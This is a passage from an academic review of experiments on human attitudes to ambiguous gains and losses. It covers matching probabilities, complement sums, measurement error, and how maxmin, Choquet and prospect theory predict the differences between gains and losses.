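Charness and colleagues used a stricter test for random choices in their main experiment. They gave 272 people six envelopes, each with 36 slips of paper, 9 to 14 of them red. For each envelope, participants bet on red, blue or green. Anyone who bets on red in one envelope should also bet on red in every envelope with more red slips, but 54 people broke this rule. Among the remaining 218, about 75 per cent were neutral to ambiguity, 15 per cent sought it and 10 per cent were averse to it. Someone who tossed a coin for each envelope to choose between red and another colour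 would break the rule 57 times out of 64, so the rule excludes most people who choose at random.

Participants then discussed their bets in pairs and chose again. When ambiguity seekers talked with neutral partners, 22 seekers became neutral and nine neutral people became seekers. When averse people talked with neutral partners, nine averse people became neutral and ten neutral people became averse. Some would probably have changed without discussion, but the contrast suggests that people give up ambiguity aversion less readily than ambiguity seeking.

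Chew, Ratchford and Sagi (2018), in *You Need to Recognise Ambiguity to Avoid It*, reached a different conclusion about careful participants. They presented a deliberately complicated version of the choice between a known and an unknown urn. People who understood the problem were as averse to ambiguity as participants usually are in the simple version, while people who understood it poorly seemed to choose at random. Voorhoeve and colleagues cite an earlier version of the paper, in which 69 per cent of those who understood the problem were averse, compared with 48 per cent of those who understood it poorly. Random choice between two options gives 50 per cent, so confusion made aversion look less common than it was.

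Differences between the problems may explain part of the conflict. Chew and colleagues used two urns, and participants in such experiments are usually more averse to ambiguity. Voorhoeve and colleagues cite figures showing that an average of 66 per cent of answers were ambiguity-averse in ten two-urn studies, compared with 27 per cent in seven one-urn studies. Charness and colleagues used a single source with three colours and let participants choose the colour, which also reduces suspicion. Apart from the loss versions by Voorhoeve and colleagues, all these experiments offered prizes, so nobody knows whether attitudes to ambiguous losses are equally unstable.

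### How error imitates non-additivity

Suppose a person has additive beliefs and no attitude to ambiguity, but something pulls her answers towards one half. If p is her belief and k is the strength of the pull, her matching probability is

m = (1 − k)p + k/2.

For an event and its complement, the beliefs p and 1 − p add up to 1, so the matching probabilities sum to (1 − k) + k = 1. For two small events with beliefs p and q, the separate matching probabilities sum to (1 − k)(p + q) + k, which is k/2 more than the matching probability of their union, (1 − k)(p + q) + k/2.

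With k = 0.4, her answers are as follows.

| Belief | Matching probability |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 |

Her answers for complementary events sum to 1 (0.26 + 0.74 and 0.32 + 0.68). Her answers for two events with a belief of 0.10 each sum to 0.52, but her answer for their union is only 0.32, a gap of 0.20, or k/2. Her insensitivity index a is 0.4, equal to the strength of the pull, k, and b is 0. Her answers therefore look the same as those of someone who dislikes ambiguity about unlikely losses and likes it about likely ones.

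Guessing can cause this pattern. If a person answers 60 per cent of the questions accurately and picks a random number between 0 and 1 for the rest, her guesses average one half, so her average answers follow the formula.

Guesses need not average one half, however. If a choice list offers known probabilities only up to 0.80, random switching points will average about 0.40. With the same k, her complement sum is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. An analyst would interpret this as ambiguity aversion for gains and ambiguity seeking for losses. A badly centred list can thus create a difference between gains and losses that does not reflect preferences. Making the list symmetrical around 0.50 can guard against this.

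### Cognitive noise or a stable trait

According to some recent theories, answers are pulled towards the middle because the problem is difficult. Enke and Graeber (2023) argue in *Cognitive Uncertainty* that when people find it hard to judge probabilities or compare lotteries, they treat different probabilities alike to some degree, so their answers move towards an intermediate value. In an earlier version of the paper, they apply this idea to choice under ambiguity, with 50:50 as the mental default.

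A person who always leans towards the middle may give 0.26 every time for an event she considers 10 per cent likely. Unlike a guesser's answers, hers are stable and monotonic, so the usual checks will not detect the bias. *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise* (Oprea and Woodford, 2026) reviews models in which such biases may be the best response to imprecise information, much as a forecaster with a poor instrument should stay close to the average.

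Evidence that difficulty matters comes mostly from outside ambiguity research. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) cites more than 30 experiments in which responses to changes in a problem were weaker when people were less certain of the right answer. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) analyses data on lotteries with known probabilities, in which people contradicted their earlier choices in 16 per cent of cases for the easiest comparisons and nearly 30 per cent for the hardest. If unions are harder to judge than single events, the answers used to test additivity may therefore contain different amounts of error. Noise is probably not the whole explanation, though. *Noise and Bias* (2025) reports two experiments, on probability judgements and lottery choices, whose results could be explained only by combining imprecision with simple rules of thumb.

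*The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes* (von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann, 2025) provides the main evidence that insensitivity is more than random error. The study measured matching probabilities for seven stock market events in six waves between 2018 and 2021, with 2,177 members of a Dutch survey panel and a €20 prize. A person's insensitivity in the first three waves predicted their insensitivity in the last three with a coefficient of only 0.36, and the coefficient for ambiguity aversion was 0.25.

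Random error lowers such coefficients even when the person has not changed. If lasting differences between people account for 0.36 of the variance in a wave's insensitivity index and random error for 0.64, the coefficient from one wave to another is 0.36. To correct for this, von Gaudecker and colleagues used one early wave as an instrument for another. They essentially divided the covariance between a late wave and the instrument by the covariance between the two early waves. If errors in different waves are unrelated, only lasting differences contribute to either covariance, so the ratio is 0.36/0.36 = 1 for a trait that never changes. The corrected coefficients were 0.97 for insensitivity and 0.95 for aversion.

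Errors that vary from one wave to the next therefore cannot explain why some people are consistently more insensitive than others. But a lasting habit of giving answers closer to the middle would also produce stable differences between people, and the size of people's random errors was just as stable, with a corrected coefficient of 0.99. Stability therefore shows that insensitivity is a characteristic of the person, but it doesn't show that this characteristic is an attitude to ambiguity.

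Bets on another topic give some evidence against a fixed habit. When the same people bet on winter temperatures, their insensitivity was 0.05 higher on average than when they bet on the stock market, and it was less consistent across the two topics than their ambiguity aversion. Von Gaudecker and colleagues suggest that people may perceive different amounts of ambiguity in the two domains. Differences in difficulty could have the same effect.

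### Remedies and their costs

Repeating questions is the simplest way to detect unstable answers, but it makes the experiment longer, and participants may remember their answers or change their attitude as they gain experience. Averaging the repeats reduces random variation but doesn't remove the bias towards the middle. If a person answers 0.10 in 60 per cent of the repeats and guesses in the rest, with her guesses averaging 0.50, then with enough repeats her average approaches 0.26, while her median is 0.10. Neither the average nor the median corrects the bias if she leans towards the middle every time.

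An error model uses all the answers together. Von Gaudecker and colleagues assume that each matching probability is the sum of a systematic part, which rises linearly with the person's belief, and a random error that averages zero. For each person, they estimate ambiguity aversion, insensitivity and the typical size of the error. Monotonicity violations count as error because the line cannot slope downwards. However, the results depend on these assumptions. If someone's guesses pull her average answers towards one half, the fitted line will be flatter, and much of that pull will be counted as insensitivity.

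Using one measurement as an instrument for another needs fewer assumptions about individual answers, but it corrects estimates of relationships across a group and doesn't improve any one person's matching probability. The researcher needs at least two measurements of the predictor, and another of the outcome if she is testing stability over time. If the same misunderstanding affects all of them, the correction will treat it as part of the person's attitude.

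Many researchers instead exclude people who give inconsistent answers. The number excluded depends heavily on the rule. In the Dutch panel, 14 per cent of the pairs that could violate monotonicity did so, and in each wave 55 per cent of people had at least one violation. Some people made many more errors than others, because about 70 per cent would have had at least one violation among their eight pairs if everyone had been equally prone to error and the errors had been independent. Von Gaudecker and colleagues dropped only 2 per cent of the observations, from people who chose the same option every time and answered unusually fast.

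Excluding everyone with a violation would have left a sample that no longer represented the population, because the group with the noisiest answers was the oldest and had the least education and the lowest numeracy. The rule would also have removed insensitive people more often than others who made errors of the same size. Suppose random errors have a standard deviation of 0.10, and a person considers one event 0.20 more likely than a smaller event within it. If her answers fully reflect this difference, she will reverse the two events about 8 per cent of the time. If her line has a slope of 0.4, close to the average in the panel, the two matching probabilities are only 0.08 apart and she will reverse them about 29 per cent of the time. The people who remain are therefore more likely to have additive probabilities for small events, even if the rule was meant only to remove careless answers.

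The number of violations also depends on the questions. In the panel, people reversed the order of two events 10 per cent of the time when they judged the events' past frequencies to be far apart (0.69 and 0.22), but 24 per cent of the time when the judged frequencies were closer (0.69 and 0.47). An experimenter who asks about events with similar frequencies will therefore exclude more people than one who asks about events with very different frequencies, even if the participants are equally careful. Voorhoeve and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping inconsistent participants and reporting attitudes separately for each level of consistency.

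## Why gains and losses may differ

Even people who answer carefully can have different complement sums for gains and losses. In most theories of choice under ambiguity, a person whose sum for gains is below 1 has a sum for losses above 1, often by exactly the same amount. In prospect theory, the two sums can vary independently. To compare the predictions, let the utility of winning a prize be 1, losing be −1, and no change be 0.

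### Planning for the worst case

Under maxmin expected utility, a person considers a range of probabilities possible and values each option by its lowest expected utility. Suppose she thinks the chance of an event E is between 0.20 and 0.50, so the chance of not-E is between 0.50 and 0.80. When she can win, the lowest chance is the worst case. When she can lose, it is the highest. Her complement sums are therefore

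gains: 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70,

losses: 0.50 + 0.80 = 1.30.

Each sum differs from 1 by 0.30, the width of the range. Such a person never seeks ambiguity, because she assigns every loss the highest probability in her range. Di Mauro and Maffioletti (1996), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Ambiguity*, also derive the prediction that people who plan for the worst case will pay extra for insurance that removes an ambiguous risk, however likely the loss.

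Alpha-maxmin is less extreme. It gives the worst case a weight of α and the best case a weight of 1 − α. If α is 0.7, the matching probability for losing on E is 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.41, and for losing on not-E it is 0.71, which makes 1.12. The corresponding figures for gains are 0.29 and 0.59, which make 0.88. For a range of width d, the sums are

gains: 1 − (2α − 1)d,

losses: 1 + (2α − 1)d.

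An α below one half reverses both deviations, and an α of one half removes them. But a person with an α of one half can still fail the other checks of additivity. Suppose she thinks one colour in a ten-colour urn has a chance between 0.08 and 0.28, and the other nine together have a chance between 0.72 and 0.92. Her matching probabilities are 0.18 and 0.82, the same as the insensitive person's in the first section's example.

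### The mirror rule

In Choquet expected utility, the theory that Schmeidler built on event weights, a person ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst. The best outcome gets the weight of the event that produces it, and the worst gets whatever weight remains. If she can win on not-E, the prize has weight W(not-E), so

m⁺(not-E) = W(not-E).

If she can lose on E, her best outcome is to lose nothing, which happens on not-E and again has weight W(not-E). That leaves 1 − W(not-E) for the loss. A known probability p of the same loss has a value of −p, so the two are equally bad when

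m⁻(E) = 1 − W(not-E) = 1 − m⁺(not-E).

This result, the mirror rule, also holds if the person distorts known probabilities, provided she ranks outcomes the same way when probabilities are known. The known loss then has weight 1 − w(1 − p), and setting this equal to 1 − W(not-E) gives the same result.

Writing the rule for both E and not-E and adding the two lines gives

m⁻(E) + m⁻(not-E) = 2 − [m⁺(E) + m⁺(not-E)].

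If the complement sum is 0.85 for gains, it must therefore be 1.15 for losses. The rule also requires the average for single events with losses to equal 1 minus the average for unions with gains, and the average for unions with losses to equal 1 minus the average for single events with gains. As a result, the insensitivity index a and the aversion index b each have the same value for gains as for losses. Maxmin satisfies the rule, and so does alpha-maxmin if α is the same for gains and losses.

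This is because, in these theories, a sure amount common to all outcomes does not affect preferences. Losing €10 on red is the same as winning €10 on black and paying €10 whatever happens. If a person prefers a known chance of winning to an ambiguous one, subtracting the same utility from every outcome of both options should not change her preference. Theorists call a condition of this kind weak certainty independence.

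Trautmann and Wakker (2018), in *Making the Anscombe-Aumann approach to ambiguity suitable for descriptive applications*, compared gains and losses in a small experiment and found more ambiguity seeking for losses. They set the payoffs in utility instead of money, so the result applies directly to theories of ambiguity. They say it contradicts most of the theories economists use, including maxmin, alpha-maxmin and Choquet expected utility.

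The fourfold pattern that Baillon and Bleichrodt found with stock indices is weaker evidence on this point, because it is consistent with the mirror rule. Their participants avoided ambiguity about likely gains and unlikely losses, and sought it about unlikely gains and likely losses. Under the rule, a person who treats a 0.90 chance of winning like 0.82 also treats a 0.10 chance of losing like 0.18, so she avoids ambiguity both times. If she treats a 0.10 chance of winning like 0.18, she also treats a 0.90 chance of losing like 0.82, so she seeks ambiguity both times. To test the rule, a researcher has to compare the sizes of the deviations or use events with a chance near one half.

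### Two theories that loosen the rule

In the variational model of Maccheroni and colleagues, a person considers many probabilities but adds a penalty for implausible ones before she takes the minimum. Suppose she finds 0.50 the most plausible chance of E, and the penalty for a chance of q is 2(q − 0.50)². A prize on E is then worth the lowest value of

q + 2(q − 0.50)²,

which is 0.375. Her matching probability for a loss is the highest value of q − 2(q − 0.50)², which is 0.625. The figures for not-E are the same, so her sums are 0.75 and 1.25, as the mirror rule requires.

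The rule holds here only because the gain and the loss change her utility by equal amounts. If losing has a utility of −2, the penalty matters half as much by comparison. Her matching probability for a loss then rises to 0.75, and her complement sum rises to 1.50. In this model, a person who minds losses more than she enjoys gains will deviate further from additivity when she can lose, but her sum for losses still cannot fall below 1.

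The smooth model of Klibanoff and colleagues has no worst case. A person assigns a probability to each possible composition of the urn, works out her expected utility for each, and transforms these values with a function φ before averaging them. A concave φ makes her averse to ambiguity. Suppose the chance of E is either 0.10 or 0.90, she considers both equally likely, and φ(x) = √(1 + x). For a loss,

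√(1 − m) = ½√0.90 + ½√0.10,

so m = 0.60, and the complement sum is 1.20. For a gain, m is about 0.473 and the sum is about 0.95. The directions are the same as under maxmin, but the loss sum deviates from 1 by about four times as much, because this φ is more curved at low utilities.

If φ is concave for gains and convex for losses, both sums can fall below 1. When φ is √x for gains and −√(−x) for losses, every matching probability in the example is 0.40, so both sums are 0.80. Trautmann and Wakker accept that the smooth model can accommodate this reversal of attitudes between gains and losses, but they object that it cannot explain why the same person seeks ambiguity about unlikely events and avoids it about likely ones.

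### Separate weights in prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, apply the ranking of outcomes to gains and losses separately. A person has one set of event weights for gains, W⁺, and another for losses, W⁻, and likewise two functions, w⁺ and w⁻, for known probabilities. Her matching probability for a loss therefore satisfies

w⁻(m⁻(E)) = W⁻(E).

Choquet expected utility requires that W⁻(E) = 1 − W⁺(not-E), a condition Tversky and Kahneman drop. Without it, someone whose complement sum for gains is 0.85 may have a sum of 1.15, 1.00 or 0.85 for losses. Loss aversion does not affect these sums.

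The original 1979 version of prospect theory used the same weighting function for gains and losses. If a person's event weights are also the same for both, m⁻(E) equals m⁺(E), and her two complement sums are equal, rather than adding up to 2 as under the mirror rule. Someone averse to ambiguous gains must then seek ambiguous losses to the same degree.

When an option mixes gains and losses, the separate weights need not add up to 1. Wakker (2025), in *The History of Prospect Theory for Risk and Its Future for Ambiguity*, recalls that he wrote down the same formula in the late 1980s but threw the paper away because he wrongly concluded that such weights would lead people to choose plainly inferior options.

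Tversky and Kahneman restrict the shape of the weights by assuming that a change in likelihood matters more near impossibility or certainty than in between. To illustrate this, they asked 156 money managers two questions about the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In the first, 68 per cent preferred a sure $25,000 to an option that paid $25,000 for a change below 30 points, nothing for 30 to 35 points, and $75,000 above that. The second question was the same except that both options paid nothing for a change below 30 points, and 77 per cent preferred the one that could pay $75,000. Savage's sure-thing principle requires the same choice in both questions, but 53 per cent of the managers switched. Giving up the money for a change of 30 to 35 points mattered more when the $25,000 was otherwise certain.

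The managers' choices reflect event weights for gains and don't directly imply anything about matching probabilities. If a person distorts known and unknown probabilities equally, the distortion cancels and her matching probabilities are additive. They show insensitivity only if she discriminates less between unknown probabilities than between known ones. *Expectation Formation in an Evolving Game of Uncertainty* (Foster, Frijters and colleagues, 2018) describes this weaker discrimination as the usual finding. Under this assumption, prospect theory predicts that lower and upper additivity (LA and UA) will both be positive for losses as well as gains, but it still doesn't restrict the complement sum.

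The table collects the predictions. Its last column concerns a person who avoids ambiguity about unlikely losses and seeks it about likely ones.

| Theory | Complement sum for gains | Complement sum for losses | Mixed attitude to losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savage's theory | 1 | 1 | impossible |
| Maxmin | at most 1 | 2 minus the gain sum | impossible |
| Alpha-maxmin, same α for both | any | 2 minus the gain sum | possible |
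| Variational | at most 1 | at least 1; 2 minus the gain sum if utilities are equal in size | impossible |
| Smooth, φ concave throughout | at most 1 | at least 1 | impossible |
| Smooth, φ convex for losses only | at most 1 | at most 1 | impossible |
| Choquet | any | 2 minus the gain sum | possible |
| Prospect theory | any | any | possible |
| Prospect theory with insensitivity | any | any | expected for extreme events |

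### Anchoring and adjustment

These theories describe how people choose but do not explain why they weight events this way. Psychologists have proposed several explanations. Einhorn and Hogarth (1983), in *Ambiguity and Uncertainty in Probabilistic Inference*, suggest that people start from a single number, the anchor, and adjust it by imagining other values it could have had. In one of their experiments, 32 people read that witnesses to a hit-and-run accident disagreed about whether the car was green or blue, and judged how likely each colour was. The anchor for each colour was the share of witnesses who had named it.

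For an anchor p, the adjusted probability is

S(p) = p + θ(1 − p − p^β).

Here θ, between 0 and 1, is the amount of ambiguity, and β expresses the person's attitude to it. A low anchor leaves more room for higher values, so people adjust it upwards, and they adjust a high anchor downwards. When β is above 1, higher values get more weight in the person's imagination than lower ones. Adding the formulas for an event and its complement gives

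S(p) + S(1 − p) = 1 + θ[1 − p^β − (1 − p)^β].

With θ = 0.25 and an anchor of 0.36, the results are as follows.

| β | S(0.36) | S(0.64) | Complement sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 1.12 |

Einhorn and Hogarth call the sum in the top row "sub-additive", the reverse of the mathematical usage.

They describe β as an attitude "in the circumstances", so it could depend on whether a person can win or lose. A cautious person would focus on lower chances of winning and higher chances of losing, so her β would be below 1 for gains and above 1 for losses. If her β were 0.5 for both, her complement sum would be 0.90 for both, and she would appear to seek ambiguity about losses.

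The model's prediction for losses also depends on which probability a person adjusts. Di Mauro and Maffioletti set the utility of the bad outcome at zero, so only the adjusted chance of avoiding the loss matters. With β = 0.5, a person facing a 0.36 chance of loss adjusts her 0.64 chance of avoiding it to 0.53, and so treats the loss as if it had a known chance of 0.47. If we instead set the utility of losing nothing at zero, only the adjusted chance of the loss matters, and she treats that chance as 0.37. The choice of zero point matters only because the two adjusted probabilities don't sum to 1.

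Under either form of the model, people avoid ambiguity about unlikely losses and switch to seeking it as the loss becomes more likely. For a person who adjusts the chance of the loss itself with β = 2, the switch comes at a probability of about 0.62. Di Mauro and Maffioletti tested for this switch in 12 auctions with six to eight people each. Participants received £10, faced a 3, 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of losing it, and bid to remove the risk. Ambiguity had only a weak effect on average bids, and the results did not strongly support the model. The model had done better in Hogarth and Kunreuther's earlier studies of insurance. Bids in the auctions are prices, however, and may differ from matching probabilities for the reasons Trautmann and colleagues found with prizes.

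Complement sums allow a sharper test. For a given β, the expression in square brackets has the same sign for every anchor strictly between 0 and 1. A constant β therefore could not explain a person's answers if her sum was reliably above 1 for one pair of complementary losses and below 1 for another. The sum should also deviate most from 1 when the events have even chances. In the version with witnesses, Einhorn and Hogarth divide θ by the number of reports, so a deviation that stayed the same as reports accumulated would also count against the model.

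In Hogarth and Einhorn's later model, *Venture Theory* (1990), the amount of imagining also depends on the size of the payoffs, so matching probabilities should change with the stake. The students in Inukai and Takahashi's study gave similar answers at every size of loss, although hypothetical stakes may have weakened the effect.

### Hope and fear

Viscusi and Chesson (1999) attribute the switch to emotion. Sozzo (2019), in *Representing Attitudes Towards Ambiguity in Hilbert Space*, illustrates their idea with a patient whose doctor gives a definite probability of serious disease, while other doctors give much lower or much higher figures. If the first doctor's figure is low, the patient fears that the higher ones are right and prefers the definite figure, but if it is high, the patient takes hope from the disagreement. Sozzo reports that Viscusi and Chesson found such shifts among managers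 facing environmental uncertainty, and that Ho, Keller and Keltyka found them in managers' investment decisions.

Hope and fear reverse roles when the outcome is a prize instead of a loss. Einhorn and Hogarth describe an example from Ellsberg with two urns, each holding 1,000 numbered balls. In the first, each number from 1 to 1,000 appears once. In the second, a given number may appear on anywhere from none to all of the balls. Many people who would win by drawing number 687 prefer the second urn, although they avoid ambiguity when the chance of winning is one half. If drawing 687 meant a loss, fear should make the same people choose the first urn.

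Hope and fear shift the subjective probabilities of an event and its complement in opposite directions, so a person's complement sum can stay near 1, as it does under likelihood insensitivity. A researcher who used only even chances could miss the effect entirely.

It would count against the account if people regularly sought ambiguity about very unlikely losses or avoided it about nearly certain ones. Results for probabilities near the middle of the scale are weaker evidence, because the account doesn't specify the probability at which fear gives way to hope. The account could also be tested by varying the strength of the emotion. Foster and colleagues mention that probability distortions may be stronger in emotionally richer settings. If people were just as insensitive to the chance of losing a few euros as to the chance of losing their home, emotion would be an unlikely cause.

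### Reflection around a reference point

People may also judge outcomes as changes from a reference point and reverse their attitude to uncertainty between gains and losses. Tversky and Kahneman note that, when probabilities are known, people commonly seek risk when choosing between a sure loss and a substantial chance of a larger one. Someone who takes such a gamble may also prefer an unknown chance of losing to a known one, because the true chance could be lower than she fears. If she does, and is averse to ambiguous gains, her complement sum is below 1 for both gains and losses.

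Wakker describes attitudes to losses as only partly reflected, whereas complete reflection would make the complement sums for gains and losses equal. The results of l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2017), who studied almost 3,000 students in 30 countries, fit Wakker's description. The students were averse to ambiguity about gains in every country, and much less averse to ambiguity about losses. Weak aversion puts the complement sum for losses a little above 1. Complete reflection would put it below 1, and the mirror rule would put it as far above 1 as the sum for gains is below 1.

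If reflection is the cause, moving the reference point should change the answers. A person who sees €300 as hers and may lose it should respond differently from one who sees the same €300 as a prize she may fail to win. Voorhoeve and colleagues found no such difference, which counts against reflection only if their participants felt they were losing money.

### A limit of understanding

Likelihood insensitivity may have little to do with preference. Wakker attributes it to a poor grasp of probabilities and the differences between them. Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating imprecise or conflicting beliefs*, likewise treat it as a cognitive component that comes before preference and is independent of aversion or seeking. A person who cannot tell a 10 per cent chance from a 20 per cent chance will have the same difficulty whether the event brings a gain or a loss, so her insensitivity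 index should be about the same for both.

Insensitivity centred on one half cannot make a person's complement sums differ, but it can make gains and losses appear to differ if a researcher asks mainly about unlikely events or mainly about likely ones.

The explanation would lose support if the same people, asked about the same events, had clearly different insensitivity indexes for gains and losses. But this difference could still arise if they thought harder about one kind of question, or if one set of questions was more confusing. Equal indexes would not support prospect theory alone, because the mirror rule also predicts them. The aversion index better distinguishes prospect theory from Choquet expected utility, because only Choquet expected utility requires it to be equal for gains and losses.

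### Whether prospect theory fits by ruling out less

Prospect theory best described the choices in Baillon and Bleichrodt's experiments. One objection is that it could hardly have done worse than its rivals, because it allows more patterns of choice. If a person's complement sum for gains is 0.85, Choquet expected utility allows only a sum of 1.15 for losses, whereas prospect theory allows any sum from 0 to 2. Unless we restrict the shape of the weights, a person who bets on single events can contradict prospect theory only by violating monotonicity, for example by treating a fall in the index as more likely than "a fall or a rise".

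Measurement error makes the comparison more uneven. Even a person who follows the mirror rule perfectly will seldom produce a sum of exactly 1.15 from a choice list with steps of 0.10. A researcher who counts every small miss as a failure will therefore reject the strict theory for many people who follow it, but will hardly ever reject the permissive one.

The objection is a good reason not to treat a close fit as confirmation of prospect theory, but the other theories can still be refuted. If the loss sums of people averse to ambiguous gains are too low for the mirror rule by more than error can explain, the rule is wrong for those people, regardless of what else could have fitted their answers. Prospect theory also adds less flexibility than it appears to. Trautmann and Wakker point out that weak certainty independence can still hold among gains alone and among losses alone. The only change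 they needed to explain the violations they found was dependence on a reference point.

Adding insensitivity also makes prospect theory easier to refute. People would contradict it if their matching probabilities for unlikely losses added up to less than the matching probability for the union, or if removing an event from a certain loss made less difference to them than removing it from an uncertain one. Maxmin makes the opposite prediction about the second comparison, that UA can never be positive for losses. Measuring matching probabilities for single losses and their unions can therefore provide evidence against either theory.

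## What measured probabilities for losses show

Experimenters have measured how people respond to ambiguous losses that depend on share prices, rainfall or draws from urns. In most cases people gave unlikely losses too much weight and likely losses too little, so the weights of unlikely loss events added up to more than the weight of their union. The sum for an event and its complement averaged slightly above 1 in some experiments and below 1 in others.

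### Small losses and their unions

In two experiments with gains and losses, Baillon and Bleichrodt elicited matching probabilities for changes in stock indices and found the fourfold pattern described earlier. Prospect theory fitted their data better than alpha-maxmin and Choquet expected utility did, and most of the patterns they observed conflicted with theories in which a person always avoids or always seeks ambiguity. People who show the fourfold pattern overweight unlikely losses and underweight likely ones, so when several unlikely losses together make a likely one, the weights of the unlikely losses add up to more than the weight of the likely one.

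The excess was very large for rainfall. In an online survey in July 2022, residents of Osaka answered questions about the heaviest hour of rain the city would have that August. The three events were less than 30 mm, 30 to 50 mm, and more than 50 mm, and participants also answered about the complement of each, which is the union of the other two. One group could win ¥1,000 (about $8), and another imagined losing it. In the loss group, the insensitivity index a averaged about 0.95. By the formula for three events, the average matching probability was only 0.015 higher for a union than for a single event, although additivity requires a difference of 0.33. The matching probabilities of two single events therefore summed to almost twice that of their union.

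Two other groups in the survey faced a box of 100 balls in up to ten colours. For losses, a was about 0.73. Each extra colour added less than 0.03 to the matching probability, compared with the 0.10 expected for someone neutral towards ambiguity. On average, participants overweighted losses that depended on one or three colours and underweighted those that depended on six, seven or nine.

The index is so close to 1 that many people may have ignored the events. Someone who switches at the same row of every choice list has an a of exactly 1. If she also makes small random errors, her a will exceed 1, violating monotonicity, about half the time. In the loss groups, 33 per cent of people had an a above 1 for rainfall and 28 per cent for the box, compared with 29 and 20 per cent in the gain groups. If two-thirds of the loss group ignored the events and nobody else violated monotonicity, about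 a third would have an a above 1, as was observed for rainfall.

The survey repeated one question for each participant, and the average answer hardly changed. Individuals may still have answered inconsistently, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

A short reasoning test in the same survey suggests that insensitivity is related to understanding. People who got fewer than two of its three questions right were more insensitive, although the difference was significant only for the box. The survey also asked about precautions against flooding, such as storing water, checking evacuation routes and buying insurance. Among people with high test scores, those who were more insensitive in the rainfall questions about gains had taken fewer precautions. Insensitivity in the questions about losses did not predict precautions, which is disappointing for a measure of attitudes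 to loss, but most people in the loss group had an index near 1, so there was little variation to predict from.

Students were much more sensitive in an international experiment. In *Off the Charts*, L'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018) elicited certainty equivalents from 2,939 students in 30 countries, who could lose up to €20 from an endowment. The students first valued losses that depended on an urn with eight balls numbered 1 to 8, then the same losses with an urn whose eight balls could each have any of these numbers. The chance of losing ranged from 1/8 to 7/8.

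The researchers took the difference between the two certainty equivalents and divided it by the amount at stake, which puts the result on a scale like that of probabilities. In their regression, an ambiguous loss with a neutral probability of p receives an extra weight of

0.081 − 0.095p.

The extra weight is about 0.07 when the chance of a loss (p) is 1/8 and almost zero when it is 7/8. If we add this weight to p and treat the total as a matching probability, the answers lie on a line with an intercept of 0.081 that reaches 0.986 at certainty. Lower additivity (LA) is then about 0.08 and upper additivity (UA) about 0.01. The students gave unlikely losses more weight separately than together, but their weights were almost additive near certainty.

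This implies an a of about 0.10, against 0.73 for the box in Osaka. Part of the gap comes from the method. Certainty equivalents usually respond too weakly even to known probabilities, and the subtraction does not correct for this. If they rise only 0.6 times as fast as the known chance of losing, they rise 0.505 times as fast for ambiguous losses, and the index on the scale of matching probabilities is 1 − 0.505/0.6, or about 0.16. L'Haridon and colleagues also elicited the values for known and ambiguous losses in separate blocks. They regard their figures as a lower bound, because people react more strongly to ambiguity when they compare it directly with a known risk.

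### A slight preference and a strong dislike

Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, found a less clear pattern for unlikely losses. All participants received €20 and picked a colour before they knew what the colour was for. Each then faced only one kind of bet. In one group, 73 people could each lose the €20 if a chip of their colour came out of a bag with up to ten colours in unknown proportions. They first chose between this bet and one with a known 0.10 chance of losing the €20, and then completed a choice list.

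In the first choice, 63 per cent preferred the ambiguous loss. The median matching probability was 0.09, as close to the neutral value of 0.10 as the list allowed. The list's rows were 0.03 apart and one offered exactly 0.10, so someone who was indifferent at that row was recorded at either 0.085 or 0.115. Ten colours at 0.09 each sum to 0.90, which suggests superadditivity, but the shortfall from 1 may only reflect the spacing of the rows.

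Kocher and colleagues classified everyone at these two values as neutral and looked at the other 25 people separately. The direction reversed in this group, 72 per cent of whom had preferred the known loss in the first choice. Their median matching probability was 0.15.

The published percentages explain the reversal. Only seven of the 46 people who had first chosen the ambiguous loss fell outside the neutral range, compared with 18 of the 27 who had chosen the known loss. Overall, most people were indifferent or slightly preferred the ambiguous loss, while a minority clearly disliked it. The group therefore looks ambiguity seeking when everyone's first choice is counted, but ambiguity averse when people close to neutral are left out.

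The list may have strengthened the second result. It ran from 0.01 to 0.25, with three rows below 0.10 and five above. If people outside the neutral range had switched at random, five in eight would have appeared averse to the ambiguous loss. The list for a chance of one half ran from 0.25 to 0.65 and was skewed the other way, so random switching would have made five in eight appear ambiguity seeking. People outside the neutral range did lean in these directions. The first choices, made without a list, leaned the same way, so the skew cannot be the whole explanation, but it makes the medians of 0.15 and 0.43 for these people less reliable.

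### Complement sums

If a person thinks two colours are equally likely, her complement sum is twice her matching probability for one of them. A reliable difference between that sum and 1 reflects a general liking or dislike of ambiguity.

Kocher and colleagues found no such attitude in the group that could lose €20 on one of two colours. Of the 73 people, 48 per cent chose the ambiguous loss. The median matching probability was 0.53, again the value next to neutral, and 78 per cent were in the neutral range. Doubling the unrounded median gives 1.05, but even an indifferent person's answers would have given 0.95 or 1.05.

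Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating ambiguity preferences and perceptions in multiple prior models*, found a slight tendency in the opposite direction. They asked 2,991 members of a representative American panel to imagine losing $15 if a purple ball came out of a box, and to choose between a box with 50 purple and 50 orange balls and one with unknown proportions. About 40 per cent chose the unknown box, 34 per cent the known one, and 27 per cent said they were indifferent. After up to four rounds of questions, the average matching probability was 0.486 and the median 0.50. Doubling the average gives a complement sum of 0.97.

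With so many participants, sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.03. But 42 per cent of them contradicted an earlier choice in at least one of the two questions that Dimmock and colleagues included to check consistency. The share of indifferent answers is also hard to interpret. It was only 10 per cent in the corresponding question about gains, which came first and offered real money. The question about losses came last, and clicking "Indifferent" was the quickest way to finish.

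In the 30-country experiment, the average extra weight on ambiguous losses was 0.034. If we treat this as a difference in probability, the probabilities of an event and its complement sum to about 1.07. Students in most countries were averse to ambiguous losses, so the typical sum was above 1. L'Haridon and colleagues could not rule out neutrality in a few countries, including Peru, Tunisia and the United Kingdom. Students in Nigeria sought ambiguity, and those in Cambodia avoided it far more than the rest.

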